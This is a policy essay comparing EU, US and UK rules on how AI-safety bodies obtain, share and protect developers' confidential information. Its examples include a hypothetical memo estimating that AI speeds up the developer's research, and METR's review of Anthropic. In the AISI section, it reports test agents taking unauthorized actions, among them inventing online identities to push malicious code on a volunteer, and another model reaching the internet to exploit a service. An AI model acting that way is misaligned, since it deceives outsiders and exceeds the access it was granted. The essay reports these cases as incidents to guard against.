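AISI's agreements with developers are harder to withhold than the files developers share under them. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal held that a contract between a council's airport and Ryanair was not information the council had "obtained" from the airline, because the two had agreed its terms together. On that reasoning, section 41 would not protect an AISI agreement as a whole, though it could protect a technical description the developer had supplied for it. The department would need another exemption to withhold the rest, probably one with a public interest test.

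The known requests have not really tested whether these agreements are exempt from disclosure. One asked the government for every current and former access agreement, memorandum and contract with 14 named organizations, including Anthropic. The government refused under section 12, which lets departments reject requests that would cost too much to answer. For central government, the limit is equivalent to about 24 hours of staff time. A request for one AISI agreement with one developer would be much harder to reject on cost.

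Other requests concerned less sensitive matters. In September 2024 someone asked about the guests and budget for an AISI conference in San Francisco, and the department released part of the information within a week (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024)). The company Valliance later asked what the government's agreement with OpenAI had achieved. According to IT Brief UK, Valliance said the reply indicated that no trials had taken place. That agreement was about using AI in public services, so the reply doesn't reveal AISI's testing terms.

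Developers have a weak position in this procedure. Official guidance encourages departments to consult a company before releasing its information, but the company has no veto. A requester who is refused information can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, whereas a developer that wants to stop the release of its document must go to court, and can do so only if it learns of the decision in time. Developers would therefore benefit from a clause in the AISI agreement that guarantees advance notice.

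### What AISI publishes about developers' models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has become more willing to name models. In its *Fourth progress report* in 2024, it announced its first published test results, which covered models that were already public but identified them only by colours. By the end of the year, it had published joint reports with its American counterpart on two named models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

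Some findings combine test results from many models. Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that, according to AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). A trend like this is useful to the public and reveals almost nothing about how any one developer trains its models.

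AISI has also published an account of an awkward failure in its own testing. According to eWeek, AI agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized during 122 test runs in late July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards.

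AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Narayan said that standard security measures and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI is now tightening its limits on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. There is no report that a developer's secrets leaked, but the incident should worry developers that lend AISI their models, because an agent that can reach real people on the internet could perhaps also send them files from the test environment.

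The public record doesn't show whether developers can review AISI's findings before publication or block their release. Some review is likely in practice, because AISI gives developers its findings so that they can fix weaknesses, and it would be irresponsible to publish a jailbreak before the fix. In the 2025 collaborations, AISI also left much of the detail to the developers and directed readers to their websites.

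The July report is weak evidence that developers have no general veto over publication. Anthropic had little to gain from the report's story of an agent with false identities, but it may have agreed to publication. Even without a formal veto, developers have some influence because they can threaten to sue over confidential details or withhold the next model. A cautious official might soften a report to avoid losing access, and outsiders would have difficulty noticing.

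AISI also shares findings privately with other governments. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government said it would share test results with other countries where developers release their models, if it could do so safely and appropriately. AISI describes informing "allied governments" as part of its work. The UK has no equivalent of Article 78(5) governing this sharing, so a developer's protection depends on its agreement with AISI and the law of confidence.

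Ministers can also warn the public without revealing much. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, two ministers wrote to business leaders about the threat from AI-assisted hacking (Kendall and Jarvis, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, 2026). The ministers described new models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Companies can prepare for this threat without knowing how Anthropic trained Mythos.

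### Should AISI have legal powers?

The campaign group ControlAI points out that ministers had promised to give AISI a basis in statute in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a review of Britain's AI policy. But when asked in October 2025 about giving AISI binding functions, the government answered that existing regulators should supervise most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

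In July 2026, Narayan defended the voluntary system essentially by arguing that it worked, because the leading developers were already giving AISI their models. He did not rule out legislation. His argument had some merit at the time, since AISI had received deep access without any threat of fines, and companies may explain their systems more openly to researchers than to a regulator. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than two months later.

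Pressure for a law grew that September. The chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Researchers and lawmakers at an event in Parliament called for the government to put AISI on a statutory footing and license advanced AI (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026). A parliamentary committee also called for a dedicated AI bill that month.

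The most detailed case against relying on voluntary cooperation came on November 18, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI's work but listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. It argued that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee early access or the disclosure of incidents, and doesn't settle what happens when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

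I think the committee is right about the weakness, but the events of September only partly support its solution. The White House asked the developers to hold back, and a British statute would not bind the White House. Parliament could require a test before a developer sells a model in Britain, but an American company caught between the two governments might then release the model there later. A statute would help more when the developer itself refuses, or when it hides an incident that affects people in the UK.

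The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also thinks that a British law may not be enough without international cooperation. It is collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. A British statute could not prevent the US from asking developers to withhold models from AISI, but the US might be less likely to do so if it joined such a convention. In August 2026 eWeek reported that the government had not committed to replacing voluntary testing. Until Parliament passes a law, AISI will continue to depend on developers' consent.

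A bill could give developers stronger confidentiality protection as well as new obligations. When Parliament gives a regulator power to demand information, it often makes unauthorized disclosure a crime. The Enterprise Act 2002 does this for much of what the Competition and Markets Authority learns about businesses, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Information covered by such a ban is also absolutely exempt from disclosure under section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act. The committee's list of ten gaps does not include the lack of a secrecy duty for AISI, so developers that want one would have to ask for it. They might also want to examine the tenth gap, protection for whistleblowers, because filling it could make some disclosures easier.

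## One internal document under all three regimes

The rules are easier to compare if all three bodies want the same document. Suppose the research managers at Alder, the invented developer, write an internal memo estimating that AI makes the company's research 1.8 times as fast. They base the estimate partly on an unreleased Alder model. One annex gives that model's test scores and the computing power used to train it. A second lists the bottlenecks, the steps that still have to wait for people or chips.

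Alder also sells an older systemic-risk model in the EU, the US and the UK. It has signed the Code of Practice and has testing agreements with CAISI and AISI. The table gives the likely answers for the memo, with the least certain ones in italics.

| Question | AI Office | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it obtain the memo? | *Yes, though perhaps not every annex* | Only if Alder agrees | Only if Alder agrees |
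| Can Alder be punished for a false answer? | Yes, with a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | *Yes, for a deliberate lie* | *Only if the lie amounts to fraud* |
| Who else may read it? | Appointed experts, some panel members and, if they need it, national authorities | *Other federal agencies, unless the agreement forbids it* | *Officials with a related purpose, and perhaps allied governments* |
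| Can the public get it? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Can a rival get it? | *The rival's outside advisers might* | Not by any special route | Not by any special route |
| Can a government use it against Alder? | Yes | *Not CAISI, but perhaps the FTC* | *Not AISI, and other bodies only with difficulty* |
| What can Alder do after a leak? | Sue the EU | *Sue the US government*, and stop sharing | Sue the UK government, and stop sharing |

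### Can the AI Office demand the memo?

Alder would struggle to argue that the speed of its research is not the Commission's concern, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to consider a model's ability to automate AI research and development when they look for systemic risks. That capability is listed in an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter. Signatories must also assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the Code's description of that risk covers models that create or improve other AI on their own.

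This gives the Commission a good reason to request the memo under Article 91, since a company that measures such a speed-up has learned something about what its models can do. The introduction to the AI Act itself mentions the risk of models training other models, so a developer outside the Code would gain little by replying that the Code does not bind it.

The Commission's right to see the annexes is less certain. It can probably ask about an unreleased model if the answer helps it judge how Alder manages the risks of the model it sells. Alder could argue that the list of bottlenecks concerns staff and chips, and that the Commission does not strictly need it. The Commission could answer that the bottlenecks determine whether the research will speed up further. Both arguments are reasonable, and a compromise might be to let a few officials read that annex without keeping a copy.

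It also matters that the memo already exists. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's court held that a company must hand over existing documents even if they help to prove a breach, although the Commission can't force it to admit the breach in its answers. Sending the memo to Alder's in-house lawyer would probably not protect it. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), also a competition case, the court refused to treat a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyer as privileged. No court has applied these rulings to the AI Act, but they would fit Article 91 well.

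CAISI and AISI can only ask Alder for the memo. Alder's agreements with them may include a promise to share this kind of information, but developers' agreements with the two institutes are mostly secret, and an institute that depends on Alder's goodwill is unlikely to sue the company for withholding a memo.

### What counts as a false answer?

It is hard to call an estimate a lie, because honest people can get very different numbers. Suppose three teams at Alder estimate the speed-up at 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4, and Alder gives the AI Office only the lowest. The figure is genuine, but the answer could still be incomplete or misleading, and the Commission can fine a company for either.

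CAISI has no power to punish anyone, but under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. The law applies even if the person was not obliged to speak. An Alder executive who deliberately changed 1.8 to 1.2 for CAISI would therefore personally risk prosecution, whereas the EU's fine would fall on the company. Leaving out the two higher estimates is probably safer in the US, since prosecutors who allege concealment generally have to show a duty to disclose.

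Britain has no equally broad offence for lies to officials. Prosecutors could use the Fraud Act 2006 if Alder dishonestly made a false statement to gain money or property, or to cause someone else a loss. A lie told to avoid awkward questions would be hard to prosecute under that Act.

In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. The evaluation group METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

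Anthropic's public wording wasn't false, but a reader could easily take it to mean 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If Alder answered an EU information request in similarly careful language, it would be wise to include the number.

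### Who could read the memo and use it?

Because Alder wrote the memo, it is better protected from the public than a test score that CAISI or AISI measured itself.

The three public-records laws differ most in how they treat a strong public interest. A journalist could argue that people deserve to know how fast AI is improving itself. In the EU, an overriding public interest can defeat the protection for commercial information, and in Britain it can defeat a claim for breach of confidence. The American exemption has no such balancing test. A journalist would therefore probably have the most difficulty obtaining the memo under US law, although Congress could still obtain it.

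A rival would have its best chance of getting access to Alder's memo under the EU regime. If the Commission accused Birch, the invented rival, of a breach and had the memo in its case file, Birch's outside advisers could normally read it in full. This seems unlikely, because the Commission would have little reason to use information about Alder's research speed in a case against Birch.

A high estimate isn't a breach of the AI Act. But if the memo contradicts something else, such as a model report in which Alder told the AI Office that AI had little effect on its research, the Commission could use the memo as evidence in a case about misleading information or poor risk assessment.

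In the US, the FTC could be interested if Alder had made the same claim to customers. It could get the memo from CAISI or, more simply, demand Alder's own copy. AISI would find it harder to pass the memo to a British regulator for an unrelated purpose, unless Alder had agreed.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence of how a developer treats such a document in practice. METR saw much of the kind of information in Alder's memo, although none of the three secrecy regimes applied because METR is a nonprofit.

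Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evidence also included Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

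Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

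The public could read these conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

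Anthropic benefits from keeping embarrassing evidence private, so outsiders can't take its explanation entirely on trust, but the explanation is plausible. Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a competitor that knew which step was holding back Anthropic's research could avoid the same problem or spend more on that step.

Alder can learn from what Anthropic let METR publish. The headline estimate is worth little to a rival, who already assumes that AI speeds up research, but the annexes could be worth a great deal. Keeping the two in separate files would let Alder send an official only the estimate, argue more convincingly that the annexes are a trade secret, and know which part had been exposed after a leak.

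METR's terms offer a useful compromise for a public body. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether a finding depended on hidden evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The AI Office could do the same in a report on a developer, so that readers would at least know what kind of evidence was missing.

METR's table of redacted evidence may help the Commission get records from Anthropic, an effect the company did not want. Commission officials who read the table now know which records exist at Anthropic and can ask the company for them. They can't use Article 91 to demand the evidence from METR, because the article covers only developers.

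### How much depends on the evaluator's access

An earlier METR review had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing and did not cause them to change a conclusion. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the acceleration team saw the underlying data. Two reviews are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that an evaluator who sees more secrets has more they can't publish.

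Deep access is still useful because a developer's summary can be wrong. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed staff on how they used its model and counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

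METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. An official who received only the finished report could have missed the counting error.

A public body that gets the 1.8 in Alder's memo without the annexes has no way to check it. Such figures can change a lot with the assumptions behind them. METR's figure of 1.9 fell as low as 1.1 or rose as high as 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about the same benchmark data, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

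Staff impressions are even less reliable. According to Brinsa, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls in October that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can set up an experiment 12 times faster and still wait just as long for the chips to run it.

### Do developers tell more to bodies that can't fine them?

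Defenders of voluntary testing often argue, with some reason, that bodies without the power to fine learn more, and sooner, because developers trust them. If Alder's lawyers expect the memo to become evidence, they may tell the research managers to give their next estimate in a meeting rather than in writing. Alder must document its assessments of systemic risk, but it can make the documents blander. An AISI researcher who can't punish anyone might get a franker explanation.

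But Alder decides what that researcher sees. It could share the memo in a year when the estimate is 1.2 and withhold it when the estimate reaches 3. The body would then have frank documents about the periods that worried Alder least.

Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, although METR had no power to impose fines. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access", and Brinsa reports that it exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive the chance to try the unreleased models themselves.

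Anthropic also had motives other than trust. The company wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable, and it had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. METR would publish its conclusions, which could improve the company's reputation. A confidential report to CAISI or AISI offers less reputational benefit.

### Access to the same models

The dates when each government got access to particular models are a better test of the claim. The table shows what is publicly known about three models from 2026.

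| Model | US government | AISI | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Date not public | By late July, with some safeguards off | ENISA, from September |
| Mythos 5.1 | Asked to test new models before AISI did | Not before release | No known access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Date not public | By early September | ENISA, by September |

AISI's July tests of Mythos 5 are the best-documented case of deep access. The depth of ENISA's access to the same model is not public.

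The dates for Mythos 5 don't clearly support the claim. The British institute was testing the model well before the EU was, but the EU body was ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, which can't fine a developer under the AI Act either. If lacking that power were enough to win a developer's trust, ENISA should not have had to wait three months. Anthropic may have seen ENISA as too close to the Commission, though it gave the agency access a month after the Commission's powers had begun.

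Going by the known dates, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to ENISA and AISI at roughly the same time. The developer's choice may therefore matter more than the receiving body's legal powers.

Trust is not enough to guarantee access to a model before its release. AISI had worked with Anthropic for years and could not fine it, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 before release because the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American testers go first. The US government has leverage partly because it is the developers' home government. CAISI itself can't punish a developer, but its own department had shown in June that it could stop Anthropic from offering its models, so developers are unlikely to cooperate with CAISI only out of trust.

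The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the AI Office. Its power to demand access to a model is only four months old and apparently unused, so nobody yet knows how quickly a developer would comply.

All this evidence concerns models, but the memo contains an estimate of Alder's research speed. When AISI tests a model, the developer learns of weaknesses it can fix. Alder would get very little from AISI in return for the estimate. It might even worry that the estimate would persuade ministers to regulate it.

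There is no public record of CAISI or AISI receiving such an estimate from a developer. The AI Office should already receive some related information under the Code, including descriptions of how a company uses its model internally. The claim about trust has some support when it comes to early access to models, but the AI Office, which can impose fines, will probably learn more about this memo. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly volunteered documents to the AI Office after the summer's incidents, but it still needed formal requests to get the answers it wanted.

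### Making outside access safer

Some developers refuse access because they doubt that outsiders can keep secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to solve this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British think tank RUSI. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts in total, including some from AI companies.

The paper identifies seven security risks of outside testing: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It includes a matrix rating the severity of each risk for six types of access, from sending prompts to inspecting the model's internals, the training data or the computers. It also matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual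 protections, and assigns each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both.

The last three risks apply to Alder's memo as well as to models. An official could email it to the wrong person, a thief could use an official's password, or a consultant could still have the file a year after finishing the job. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving access only to people who need it, sharing as little data as possible, and ending access on a fixed date. Following these principles would reduce all three risks. For the memo, this could mean letting two named officials read the annexes on Alder's computers for a week.

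METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year that show these risks are real. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

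Another danger is hacking by the models under test. According to eWeek, a misconfiguration during a test by Irregular, a firm that specializes in cybersecurity evaluations, let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service. Expertise alone therefore doesn't prevent such mistakes.

The RUSI framework considers only evaluation companies and independent researchers. It excludes access by government regulators, so it doesn't cover how the AI Office should handle Alder's memo. The Commission could still borrow many of its protections, particularly for the outside experts the Commission appoints.

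The same people may also have several roles. METR examines Anthropic, works with AISI and gives technical assistance to the AI Office. There is no report that it passed Anthropic's data to either body. But if the Commission wanted METR to evaluate a model from Anthropic or a rival, it would have to consider METR's relationship with Anthropic when assessing METR's independence.

Google supported the project, and a developer has an interest in rules that emphasize security over access. But the paper also argues that developers restrict access because of security concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need to do their work well. A shared standard would make it harder for a developer to refuse access by citing vague security concerns.

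### Should developers have to disclose the speed-up?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to end the voluntary approach to this kind of information in the US. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on October 26, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, that the group had proposed a framework requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton, the administration's AI czar, was working out how the government should deal with developers.

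If Congress or the administration adopted such a rule, Alder could no longer keep its whole estimate from the US government by declining to share it. The US would then be closer to the EU on this subject, and stricter in one respect. The AI Office normally has to decide that it needs the memo and ask for it, while a standing duty would require disclosure even if no official knew what to ask for.

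Senators have discussed a more general power that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) attributes this to a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The secretary could presumably ask for Alder's memo if the speed-up affected those steps. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it might well read the developer's response.

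Congress could also act without a new law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants lawmakers to see METR's full report. A subpoena would be faster than legislation but riskier for the company, because a committee could decide how much of the evidence to publish.

Some researchers object to any secrecy about this evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young, and evaluators have no settled methods for measuring the danger, so other researchers need to see the evidence to check whether an evaluator's method works.

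Cotra's argument is strong for acceleration data, given how widely METR's own estimates varied. But publishing everything could speed up AI development, if Anthropic is right that the redacted details would help its competitors. A developer could reasonably publish its estimates, definitions and survey questions while showing the training methods and bottlenecks only to people bound to keep them secret.

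A compulsory disclosure rule would need to make the same distinction. If it required only a number, one company could report how much faster its staff felt they were working and another how much faster its models improved. For Anthropic, the first method gave about 12 and the second about 2. Regulators would need a common definition and enough of the underlying data to check each company's number, which would mean holding some of the most valuable secrets in the memo.
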